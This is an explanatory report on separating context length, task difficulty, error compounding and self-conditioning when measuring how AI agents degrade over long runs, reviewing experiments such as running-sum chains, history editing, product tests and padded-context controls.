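# Separating context length from task difficulty when measuring how AI agents degrade over long runs

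## The causes mixed together when longer agent runs fail more often

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading what they return. For example, a coding agent receives a bug report, searches the project's files, edits some of them, runs the tests, and continues until it submits a fix. A run is one attempt at one task. A step is a unit of work within a run that the agent can get right or wrong, such as finding the faulty function. A turn is one exchange with the model and may include several steps.

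The model keeps no memory between turns. At each turn the surrounding software, or scaffold, resends the instructions and the record of the run so far, including earlier outputs, file contents and error messages. This text is the model's context. Context length is the number of tokens (word pieces) in it, and it tends to grow as the run goes on. The total number of tokens used in a run is much larger, because the scaffold resends most of the record at every turn. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 software projects that would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. The median run used 7.6 million tokens, but the models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens used across all runs.

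Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed features from web applications and asked agents to restore them, with a working copy of the application to consult. When one feature was missing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 96% of tasks. When the agents had to restore a chain of eight features that depended on one another, success fell to 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

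Several other things change along with the context during an agent's run, but such results are often taken to show that the long context caused the failures. Desai and colleagues drew this conclusion from their own logs, writing that behavior degrades inside a long context. This is plausible, since language models do make more mistakes on some problems when the input is longer. However, researchers disagree on how much of this effect comes from length itself. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes most of the loss in retrieval tasks to passages that compete with the relevant one.

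### Five possible causes

The simplest cause is the number of steps. If the agent must get every step right, a longer task gives it more chances to fail, so the success rate falls even when the hundredth step is no riskier than the first. If this effect, called error compounding, is the only cause, accuracy on individual steps stays level throughout the run, while the share of fully correct runs shrinks as tasks get longer.

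Longer tasks also tend to contain harder steps. A step's difficulty here means the chance that an agent gets it wrong when given that step alone, in a short context, with the correct state supplied. If difficulty is responsible, a fresh agent will fail on the same steps about as often. Difficulty has to be measured this way because the size of a job is a poor guide to it. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on 500 tasks and found 12 tasks that no agent solved, though each needed only a small change to a single file.

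A long context may itself cause failures, for instance by making a model more likely to overlook an instruction given much earlier. If it does, accuracy on a given step should fall when a tester adds text that doesn't change the task, and recover when the tester removes it.

The record also contains the agent's own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term self-conditioning for the rise in a model's error rate that comes from seeing its earlier errors. This effect depends more on the content of the history than on its length. A model would do worse on the same next step after a history full of mistakes than after a clean one of equal length. Mistakes also persist in the files that the agent has changed, where clearing the context would not remove them. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, discusses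 a benchmark called ChainSWE, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each bug came with a correct copy of the code and 36.5% when the agents inherited their own earlier changes.

Finally, failure may make a run longer, which is reverse causation. An agent that has misunderstood a bug tries a fix, sees the tests fail and tries again. In such cases the decisive error comes before the extra length. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, expected this pattern in three coding agents and found that failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones. The evidence in SWE-Marathon can be read the same way. With the scaffold Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as streaks of identical consecutive tool calls grew longer, but an agent that issues the same call dozens of times is probably already stuck. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026),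 a report on training an agent to work at a computer's command line, describes six tasks on which that agent used between 164 and 473 turns before it ran out of time. GPT-5.6 Sol, under more generous settings, used between 6 and 40 turns on the same tasks.

### How far compounding alone can go

Error compounding has a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance of getting a step right and *n* the number of steps. If every step has the same chance, the steps are independent and the agent cannot recover from a mistake, then

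success = p^n

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives the number of steps at which success has fallen to a chosen level *s*:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a per-step accuracy of *p* = 0.99, the success rate is 61% at 50 steps, 50% at about 69 steps, and 37% at 100 steps. This calculation includes no context effect. Halving the error rate, to *p* = 0.995, moves the 50% point to about 138 steps, which roughly doubles the length of task the agent can manage. Sinha and colleagues use this relation to argue that small gains in step accuracy, which look like slowing progress on short tests, can produce large gains on long tasks.

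None of the assumptions holds exactly. Real tasks mix easy and hard steps, so the prediction must multiply each step's own chance of success. Steps are not independent when an early mistake makes later ones harder. The assumption that agents cannot recover from mistakes is often the least realistic, since a coding agent can run the tests, notice a mistake and undo it, in which case actual success will exceed p^n. Sinha and colleagues use the assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiments found that step accuracy does not stay constant. Peng and colleagues therefore treat p^n as a null model, which predicts what would happen if there were no further cause of failure. In their example, an agent succeeds at each of four separate repairs 80% of the time, so compounding predicts that it will complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four in only 10% of runs, the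 gap must have another cause, but the gap alone isn't enough to identify it.

A worked example can separate compounding from step difficulty. Suppose a short task has 20 steps, each with a 99.5% chance of success, and a long task has 100 steps, each with a 98% chance. The table gives the success rate for these two tasks and for the other two combinations, 20 steps at 98% and 100 steps at 99.5%.

| Chance of getting each step right | 20 steps | 100 steps |
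|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 90.5% | 60.6% |
| 98% | 66.8% | 13.3% |

Success falls from 90% on the short task to 13% on the long one, a drop of 77 percentage points. If the steps of the long task had been as easy as those of the short task, the agent would have completed it 61% of the time. By this calculation, the additional steps account for 30 points of the drop and the harder steps for the other 47. Context length contributes nothing, because the calculation assumes that accuracy depends only on the step. Someone who saw only the two success rates could easily blame context length for the whole drop.

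The split depends on which change comes first. If the steps become harder while the task still has 20 of them, success drops to 67%, so difficulty accounts for 24 points of the decline and the additional steps for 53. Both splits are correct. The effects of the two causes multiply. Five times as many steps, each four times as likely to go wrong, produce twenty times as many expected errors (2 instead of 0.1). A statement that some percentage of a decline "comes from" the number of steps is therefore incomplete without the comparison case.

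### Confounders and mediators

In the logs of real runs, these quantities are correlated. The work a task requires determines the minimum number of steps. More steps lower the chance of success directly, because the risk of failure at each step compounds, and they also add text to the context, which may lower it further. Hard steps are more likely to fail, and they also lengthen the context because the agent reads more files and makes more attempts. Errors enter the context and the files, where they may cause further errors, and they lead to retries, which add more text.

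*Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* explains that a confounder is a common cause of the two things being studied and does not lie on the path between them. Step difficulty confounds the relation between context length and failure because it produces both long contexts and failures, so the two would appear together even if long contexts were harmless. A mediator lies on the path between a cause and its effect. Context length is a mediator between the number of steps and failure, because more steps create more text, which may then cause mistakes.

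Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for each of the 19 agents, by between 14% and 112%. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks, so task difficulty confounded this association. When the researchers compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the relation reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. This does not show that longer runs cause success, because the comparison is between different agents, and stronger agents may simply do more checking before they submit. It does mean that the original association was largely uninformative about harm from length. Desai and colleagues ranked runs within each task by token use and found a small gap, with a pass rate of 11.3% in the lowest fifth and 8.3% in the highest.

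Statistical adjustment cannot always separate the effects of context length and task difficulty. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports an experiment on logic queries whose proofs varied in depth. The context held only the material that the proof needed, so deeper proofs came with longer contexts, and the correlation between the two was 0.97. A regression on these data gave coefficients of −1.48 for context length and −0.15 for proof depth, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers then removed the correlation by posing queries of different depths against the same context. The coefficients became −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, so the two effects were comparable in size. On the shallowest queries, accuracy still fell from 99% with a median context of 133 tokens to 86% with one of about 2,600.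 The task involved no tools and no long run, but the same problem is worse in agent logs, where there are more quantities to separate.

Which variables to adjust for depends on which effect is being measured. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of risk factors for childhood diarrhea in Kenya, points out that if factor A confounds the effect of factor B, then B mediates the effect of A. For agents, estimating the effect of context length requires holding step difficulty fixed, while estimating the total effect of difficulty requires letting context length vary. A single regression that includes both variables therefore cannot estimate both effects.

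The resulting error can also overstate harm. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated the effect of education on breast cancer. Adjusting for smoking, a mediator, raised the apparent increase in risk from 2 to 13 percentage points, because education reduced smoking in the simulation and the adjustment removed that protective path. Similarly, if the accumulated history helps an agent on balance, adjusting for context length will make additional steps look more harmful than they are in total, whereas it will make them look less harmful if the history hurts.

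### The effect of context length alone

The quantity to measure is the change in the chance of getting the next step right if only the context length were changed, while the state of the environment, the remaining work and the available information stayed the same. This report calls it the context-length effect. It is an instance of what Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls a controlled direct effect: one changes a single cause and holds all the other factors at chosen values. If *z* stands for the state, work and information, then

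context-length effect = P(next step right, long context, z) − P(next step right, short context, z)

The experimenter must set the length in both terms, because selecting runs that happened to become long would bring difficulty and reverse causation back in. Pearl contrasts this quantity with the total effect, for which one changes the cause and lets everything downstream change too.

Pearl also notes that when causes interact, the effect of one depends on the values at which the others are held. Extra text might not affect a trivial step but greatly affect a delicate one, and going from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens may have a different effect from going from 50,000 to 500,000. A finding about context length should therefore be reported with the kind of step and the range of lengths tested. Small effects can still matter. If a longer context lowered accuracy from 99% to 98% on every step of a 100-step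 task, success on the whole task would fall from 37% to 13%.

The available information is the hardest factor to hold fixed, because the history both burdens the agent and supplies facts it needs. The history may contain hundreds of lines of irrelevant test output, including the one line that identifies the bug. It also records which fixes the agent has already tried. In one of Yang and colleagues' training campaigns, a wrong setting caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary of the history to fail, which left the agents with only a short fragment. The agents repeated work they had already finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Here a shorter context produced longer runs, and Yang and colleagues concluded that growth in turns is an ambiguous sign when taken alone.

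More history can also raise the success rate. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes training an agent to work with compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of the record once the context reaches a limit. Raising that limit from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens increased accuracy from 63.0% to 66.4% on 200 real software bugs. This is a net gain, so the longer context may have done some harm that the benefit of the additional facts outweighed.

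The same difficulty affects experiments that shorten the context on purpose. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) gave models the same sequence of operations with either the full history or a shortened one, and success fell faster with the shortened history. Mittal's conclusion that the number of steps drives the decline and context length does not is too strong, because shortening the history also removed some of the model's earlier work, and that loss could hide a harmful effect of length. The results also call for caution because the models were mostly small or old and the study's projections do not follow from its own formula. A step accuracy of 0.61 over eight steps gives a success rate of about 2%, but the paper gives 42%.

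Observational comparisons of compaction provide even weaker evidence. In SWE-Marathon, one scaffold passed none of the 71 runs in which it summarized the history, but 8.9% of the runs in which it didn't. Peng and colleagues note that the summaries may have caused these failures or may only have occurred in runs that were already failing. They recommend intervening on the history directly, and they treat a fresh context, a repaired set of files and a statement of the next goal as separate interventions. A tester who restarts an agent in a short context and also tells it what to do next has changed both the context's length and the information in it.

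## Chains of equally easy steps: step count, context length and the agent's own errors

A tester can hold step difficulty constant by building a long task from one easy operation repeated many times. The tester tells the model what to do at each step and supplies every fact it needs, so late steps require no more planning or knowledge than early ones. The tester then scores each step. If accuracy per step stays level, compounding errors are enough to explain why the model completes fewer long tasks than short ones. If accuracy per step falls, the cause must be something that accumulated during the run, because the steps are equally difficult.

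### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues built a test of this kind in 2025. The model receives a dictionary that pairs each of 100 common five-letter words with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. The words arrive in a fixed order, so the model never has to decide what to do next.

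The researchers tracked two measures. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly at a given step, starting from its own previous total, so that one mistake doesn't make every later step count as wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Suppose the total is 40 and the next word is worth −12. If the model replies 29 instead of 28, it fails the step, and the run counts as a failure for task accuracy from then on. If the following word is worth 5 and the model replies 34, that step is correct because 29 + 5 = 34.

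The main experiment used two families of open models, Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4, 12 and 27 billion), with 100 runs each. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest got the first step right every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer in both families, although the task needs no knowledge that the smaller ones lack.

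A constant error rate that compounds over turns does not fit these results well. A model that answers the first turn correctly in all 100 runs could still have a true accuracy of about 97%, but at a constant 97%, task accuracy would take about 23 turns to fall to 50%. Step accuracy also fell steadily as the runs went on, which is more direct evidence against a constant error rate.

The steps are not quite equal. The total starts at zero, so the first answer requires only a lookup, but after 100 turns the total is typically several hundred away from zero, which makes the additions longer. Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately. Models that only looked up numbers, or only added two numbers, stayed close to perfect over long runs. When models were given each number directly and had to keep the running total, accuracy declined slowly, and on the full task it declined faster.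 The difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping a total while also looking things up. The lookup-only and addition-only runs also accumulated text, so text of this kind did little harm to either operation alone.

The number of steps can also grow without the number of turns, if each turn contains several words. With the total number of words fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, whereas Gemma3-12B did best with the fewest or the most words per turn and badly in between. There is no general way to convert between the effect of more turns and the effect of more steps per turn, and results from one format may not carry over to another.

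### Editing the history

In an ordinary run, the text and the model's mistakes accumulate together. Sinha and colleagues separated them by replacing the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format. In one version all the past answers were correct, and in the others a chosen share were wrong. They compared the models' accuracy at a fixed later turn, usually turn 100.

Let a₁ be step accuracy at turn 1, and a₁₀₀(e) step accuracy at turn 100 after a history in which a share *e* of the answers is wrong. The fall in accuracy then splits into two parts:

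length part = a₁ − a₁₀₀(0)

self-conditioning part = a₁₀₀(0) − a₁₀₀(e)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model scores 98% at turn 1. At turn 100, it scores 90% when every answer in its history is correct and 65% when half of them are wrong. Context length then accounts for 8 percentage points of the drop, and self-conditioning accounts for the other 25.

The second subtraction is cleaner because both histories have the same number of turns and the same format. The first compares turn 1 with turn 100, so it also picks up the longer additions described above. A correct history may also help the model, since it amounts to 99 worked examples. The length part is therefore the net result of the longer context, the longer additions and any help from the examples. To isolate length, a tester would pose the same addition, with the same total and the same word, once in a short context and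 once in a long one. The self-conditioning part depends on the chosen error share. A model that normally makes 5% errors will lose less accuracy from its own history than a test with 50% errors would suggest.

Both parts appeared in the smaller models. Their accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial value even after an error-free history, and it fell further as the researchers added errors. Larger models did better with an error-free history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, were close to perfect at turn 100, so length alone barely affected them. They still made more mistakes as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same tendency that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to continue text plausibly will follow a record full of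 mistakes with another mistake, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

The near-perfect scores come from a context that is short for an agent. A hundred exchanges of one word and one number probably come to a few thousand tokens, whereas a coding agent's context can hold tens or hundreds of thousands. The experiment shows that a hundred correct turns did not reduce these models' accuracy on a simple sum, but it did not test the context lengths that agents reach.

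By contrast, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models with thinking enabled stayed stable at turn 100 whatever the error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A thinking model writes out private reasoning before each answer, and the software then removes this reasoning from the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may attend less to earlier turns, since their reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. In the original paper, Sinha and colleagues wrote that thinking fixes self-conditioning, but in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 conference version they wrote that it mitigates the effect.

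Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same benefit, as Gemma3 models still self-conditioned. This test is harder to interpret because the researchers had to generate artificial reasoning to match the past answers they changed. Telling Gemma3 models to recheck their earlier totals helped in the early turns, but the extra text filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed.

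Removing old turns worked better. The fewer recent turns Gemma3-12B could see, the longer it sustained the task. This is possible because the next total depends only on the previous total and the new word, so the model doesn't need the older turns. In Mittal's experiment, by contrast, a shortened history made success fall faster. The Gemma3-12B result also doesn't separate the effect of context length from that of the model's own errors, since a shorter window reduces both the text and the visible errors.

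Thinking also let models carry out many more steps within one turn. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. When Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list a model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time, GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors simply compounded, GPT-5's figure would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per number.

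### Self-conditioning outside the running sum

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models that further training could change. The specific accuracies are therefore not a reliable guide to the agents of late 2026. Other experiments support the broader finding that errors in the context lead to more errors.

*Research report incorrectness cascades corrected*, an earlier preregistered study posted on the forum LessWrong, found that a model was more likely to answer a question wrongly after answering previous ones wrongly. The effect was stronger when the instructions told the model to match the accuracy of its earlier answers, which fits the idea that the model is continuing a pattern.

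*Contextual Drag*, presented at ICLR 2026, extends the finding to harder problems. In tests of 11 open and proprietary models on 8 reasoning tasks, performance dropped by 10–20% when the context contained failed attempts. The new errors resembled those in the failed attempts in structure. This effect is somewhat different from that of a wrong total many turns ago, because a failed attempt can mislead a model about the very problem it is trying to solve. It is probably closer to what happens when a coding agent tries a second fix after the first has failed.

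Changing the content of the history, even at a fixed length, can alter a model's behavior as well as its accuracy. In an experiment Peng and colleagues describe, models played repeated social-dilemma games, in which players choose whether to cooperate. Replacing the visible history with an artificial record of cooperation, while keeping the prompt the same length, restored much of the models' cooperation.

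Self-conditioning is different from carrying a wrong value forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) planted a wrong counter value in Qwen3-8B's history during a ledger task, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. Each later entry was still one higher than the entry before it, so the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues would count these steps as correct. One early mistake can therefore keep an agent wrong even if its error rate never rises.

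Evidence from realistic agent tasks is much weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three benchmarks and looked for agents that repeated their earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that about 48% of failures resembled self-conditioning on ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation), 33% on WebShop (purchases in a simulated online shop) and 20% on GAIA (questions that require web searches and other tools). They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. The repetition could also be a symptom of a hard step, as with the repeated tool calls in SWE-Marathon, and only a second run with the mistakes edited out could show which it was. The percentages are therefore best read as upper estimates of how often self-conditioning might have contributed.

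### Repeating one operation within a single answer

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also used chains of equal steps, but the model had to complete the whole chain in one answer. The simplest of the three tasks was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of a small alphabet. The second was to add two long numbers. The third was to multiply strings of Pauli operators, symbols from quantum mechanics that combine by a short table of rules, while tracking an overall factor. The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet without tools, usually on 100 problems at each length, and counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right.

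If the error rate per position were constant, the success rate at length *N* would follow an exponential curve:

success = exp(−βN)

This is the compounding formula again, with β as the error rate. Hou and colleagues fitted it to 19 combinations of model and task, and it failed on all 19. Success stayed high for short strings and then dropped much faster than the formula allows. The length at which it reached 50% ranged from 7 to 344. They describe the drop with a second formula, in which the error rate itself grows with length:

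success = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1))

With α = 1 this reduces to ordinary compounding. The fitted values of α lay between 1.003 and 1.10, and even these small differences from 1 have a large effect over many steps. For example, with β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.03, the success rate is 81% at 50 positions, compared with 95% under ordinary compounding, and 15% at 100 positions, compared with 90%.

The results firmly reject constant compounding but don't settle which formula should replace it. The stretched exponential fitted best on 14 of the 19 combinations, but Hou and colleagues keep their own formula, partly because all the candidates place the drop at about the same length.

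The drop is better supported than Hou and colleagues' explanation for it. They conclude that errors at different positions influence one another, but the same curve would appear if errors were independent and the risk at each position rose with the length of the string. Because they scored whole answers, the data can't be used to tell whether late positions were riskier than early ones or whether every position became riskier in a longer problem. They also rule out limited context length as the main cause, since the strings were far shorter than the models' maximum context. The models therefore didn't run out of room, but length could still have hurt performance well below the maximum, and each prompt contained ten problems, so the context was longer than *N* suggests.

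Accuracy drops similarly on exact copying, which seems like the easiest operation of all. In *SepSeq* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 repeated every list of up to 256 numbers perfectly, but only 14% of lists with 257 to 512 numbers. Even if its true success rate on the shorter lists had been 95%, compounding errors would have lowered it only to about 90% at twice the length. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell with length for all the frontier models it tested, and also when the strings contained more repeated passages.

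The effect of repeated passages points to a weakness in the design. Steps that repeat the same operation are not necessarily equally difficult when the model receives all the inputs at once. To copy the 400th item, a model must find its place among 399 others, many of which may look alike, so locating the right input can become harder as the list grows. The running sum largely avoids this problem because each turn supplies the next word.

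Hou and colleagues also tested whether splitting a problem helps. If the error rate per step is constant, splitting should make no difference, because two halves that each succeed with probability p^(N/2) both succeed with probability p^N. They cut the Pauli strings into pieces, prompted the model separately for each piece and then had it combine the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which success reached 50% rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. This gain is evidence against a constant error rate, and it does not depend on any fitted curve. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less. Even when all its partial results were correct, it combined them correctly only 82% of the time with two pieces and 76% with three. These errors cancelled much of the advantage when the overall factor had to be right.

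### Equal steps in training

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (ICML 2026) applies the same design to training. The tasks, which included Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, kept the decision rules and the reasoning the same and varied only the number of actions a solution required. Longer sequences alone made reinforcement learning unstable. The agent found successful sequences less often by exploring, and it was harder to tell which of its many actions had caused a success or failure. Training became more stable when the agent could use actions that combined several moves, or when the researchers divided the goal into subgoals.

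These results concern how hard it is to train an agent on long tasks. They do not show that a trained agent gets worse as a run goes on. They do suggest that agents may be weak on long tasks to begin with, because training may work less well on them.

The study also found that agents trained on shorter versions often coped with longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports weaker transfer. After training on four-step workflows, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, completed all the four-step workflows, 25% of the eight-step ones and none of the sixteen-step ones. When the model was given the correct earlier steps, its accuracy on individual steps beyond the fourth was 68.8% in eight-step workflows and 50.4% in sixteen-step ones. If the first four steps remained perfect, four more at 68.8% would give a success rate of 22%, close to the actual 25%,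 so most of the failure on eight steps seems to come from compounding at this lower step accuracy. The model's own errors cannot explain the lower accuracy, because the supplied steps were correct. The cause may be the longer context or step positions that the model had never met in training. The paper notes that its design does not separate the depth of a workflow from the material that accumulates along the way.

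### Comparing joined tasks with the product of their parts

The product test extends this reasoning from single operations to whole tasks. A tester measures an agent's success rate on each of *k* independent tasks, then gives it all *k* in one run. If the tasks do not affect one another, the chance of completing them all is the product of the separate rates:

expected success = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

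A shortfall means that doing the tasks together causes more failures than compounding predicts. The tasks need not be equally easy, because each contributes its own success rate. Peng and colleagues define the horizon residual as the natural logarithm of the ratio of expected to actual success. It is positive when the joined run does worse than predicted. In their example of four repairs, expected success is 41% and actual success is 10%, so the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41.

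Taking logarithms divides the gap among the tasks. If qᵢ is the success rate on task *i* when the agent starts it separately, and rᵢ is the success rate on the same task in the joined run, counting only runs in which every earlier task succeeded, the residual is the sum of ln(qᵢ/rᵢ). A large term for the third repair shows that the loss appears there, although its cause may lie in the first or second.

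Reliable estimates require many joined runs. With 100 trials of each repair and 100 joined runs, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a standard error of about 0.32 for the residual of 1.41. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the joined runs, because only about ten of them succeed.

Averaging success rates across projects before multiplying them can also distort the prediction for a chain of steps. Suppose an agent always succeeds on repairs in half of the projects and succeeds 60% of the time in the other half. Its average rate is 80%, which suggests a 41% chance of completing four repairs. But if all four come from the same project, the correct prediction is the average of 100% and 13% (0.6⁴), or about 56%.

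*R-Horizon* (2025) applied the product test to 25 reasoning models. It joined mathematics problems into one prompt and counted a response as correct only if every answer was right. The table compares some of its results with a simplified prediction that assumes the model's average success rate for every problem. AIME24 and AIME25 are problem sets from the 2024 and 2025 editions of an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 is an easier set.

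| Model and problem set | Success on one problem | Problems joined | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME24 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME25 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME25 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

In three of the four rows, success was less than half of what compounding predicts. The exception was Qwen3-235B-Thinking on the 2024 problems, where it came close to the prediction. It fell far short on the 2025 problems, though it solved single problems from the two sets about equally often. Interference between tasks can therefore vary with the problem set even for the same model, so one set is not enough to measure it.

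These are also thinking models, the type that did not self-condition in the running-sum experiment. Their shortfall may have several sources. Models often stopped after answering only some of the problems, and they spent more of their reasoning on the early ones. A model could fail to manage the whole job in these ways without becoming less accurate on any problem it seriously attempts. *R-Horizon* also linked the problems by replacing a number in each later one with a value that the model had to calculate from the previous answer. This adds a small amount of work that the separate success rates do not include, though errors in the linking calculation were relatively rare. REST, a related benchmark that *R-Horizon* cites, joined independent questions and also found a loss of performance.

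Training on pairs of joined problems removes some of the interference. After training on single problems, R1-Qwen-7B solved 57.9% of AIME24 problems when given one at a time and 16.7% of joined pairs, half of the 34% expected from multiplying the single-problem accuracies. After training on pairs, it solved 65.4% of single problems and 34.1% of pairs, about 80% of the expected 43%.

Kim and colleagues' study of web applications also allows a rough product test for its newer agents. Multiplying the success rates on single features gives an expected success rate on a chain of eight of 72% for Claude Opus 5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but the actual rates were 32% and 64%. The features in a chain depended on one another and may have been harder than the single ones, so step difficulty could account for part of this gap. Checking this would require separate success rates for the same features,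 each starting from a correct copy of the application.

Agents can also do better on full workflows than their results on single segments predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on workflows of up to 20 dependent segments that required calls to software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments when they were tested separately, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for all 20 if failures were independent. It actually passed 72.7%. Part of the difference arose because a full workflow was graded only on its last segment and on the earlier results that later segments needed, so some mistakes did not count. The other likely reason is that success was correlated within a workflow. An agent that understood a workflow's services tended to handle all of its segments, so failures were concentrated in fewer runs.

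*APIFlow-Bench* concludes that its data are inconsistent with independent compounding, which is correct for its grading scheme. But the long history may still have done harm. Lenient grading and correlated success raise the actual success rate above the product of the per-step rates, while interference lowers it, and the test measures only the net effect. A residual near zero is ambiguous for the same reason. Peng and colleagues warn that two reasonable ways of dividing the same task into steps could give residuals of opposite sign, and they advise testers to report a range when that happens.

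### What equal steps leave out

The designs in this section gain experimental control by removing features of real agent tasks. In the running sum, each step has one correct action, which the tester supplies. A coding agent chooses among many actions, several of which may be correct, and its choice affects how many steps remain and how hard they are. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe good performance on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

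Task accuracy also counts a run as failed after a single mistake, even one the agent could have corrected, which is a stricter standard than most users would apply over 15 turns. An agent that catches its mistakes quickly could still finish its work as its step accuracy falls, while one that never checks could fail even if its step accuracy stays level.

Steps in real projects differ in difficulty, and the hard ones may not be spread evenly. If a project ends with a difficult integration of all its parts, step accuracy will fall late in the run even if neither the length of the history nor the errors in it matter. Experiments with equally easy steps show that accuracy can fall without any increase in difficulty, but they don't measure how much of the fall in such a project is due to history length or earlier errors rather than harder steps.

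The running sum also has no environment outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experiments on self-conditioning therefore don't separate the record of an error from its effect on the world. When Sinha and colleagues corrected a past total, they corrected both the evidence of the model's mistake and the value it had to build on. For an agent these are separate, since clearing the history does not repair the files. The same paper describes an experiment by Gumaan with small models, of at most 1.7 billion parameters, in which deleting a failed step and retrying from a clean context did not raise task success. The models repeated the failed call more often than under any other treatment, presumably because the context no longer contained any record of the failure.

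## Padded-context controls: adding text without adding work

A chain of equally easy steps holds difficulty constant, but its context still grows with every step. A padded-context control separates the two by leaving the work alone and adding only text. The tester fixes a task, inserts material that contributes nothing to it, varies the amount, and compares the results with those of the unpadded task. If *L* is the number of tokens added, then

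padding effect = P(success with L added tokens) − P(success with none)

For example, a tester might take 200 small bugs and put 0, 10,000 or 50,000 tokens from an unrelated manual in front of each bug report. A negative padding effect means the added text lowered the agent's performance.

Every version of the test should use the same tasks, because averages can hide much of what padding does. If the manual makes the agent fail to fix 12 bugs it used to fix, but also lets it fix 10 it used to miss, the success rate falls by only one percentage point, although 22 results have changed. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports changes of this kind in individual answers when the prompt contained meaningless pseudo-words. On one of its measures, the damage to GPT-5.4 kept growing between 10 and 10,000 added tokens, whereas for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Some answers also change between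 identical runs, so the tester should repeat the unpadded version to count these changes.

Detecting a small effect of padding requires many tasks. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* includes a padding test with 80 decisions per length. The model made every decision correctly with up to about 800 tokens of inert text, and got three wrong with 1,200. The result is inconclusive because, if padding had no effect, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time (p = 0.25).

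The same study shows how easily padding can add work. An earlier version of its filler happened to mention a new artifact (the study's term for an item that a workflow uses or produces). This gave the model one more name to rule out, and accuracy was only 75–80%. The label "padded" can also mislead, since Mittal uses it for a condition that adds no text.

### The same question in a longer input

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote true-or-false questions that required combining two facts. One fact might place a person in a room and the other describe that room's floor, with the question being whether the person is in a room with a marble floor. They embedded the two facts in inputs of about 250 to 3,000 tokens. Average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68% as the inputs grew. Guessing would score about 50%, so the models lost more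 than half of their margin over guessing. Part of the loss came from models more often giving no answer or leaning towards "false".

One version used only more copies of the two relevant paragraphs as padding, so there was no irrelevant text to search through. Accuracy still fell for every model, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant padding. These models are now very old, and 3,000 tokens is a tiny context for a current agent. The study is more useful today for its design, which later work has followed, than for its results.

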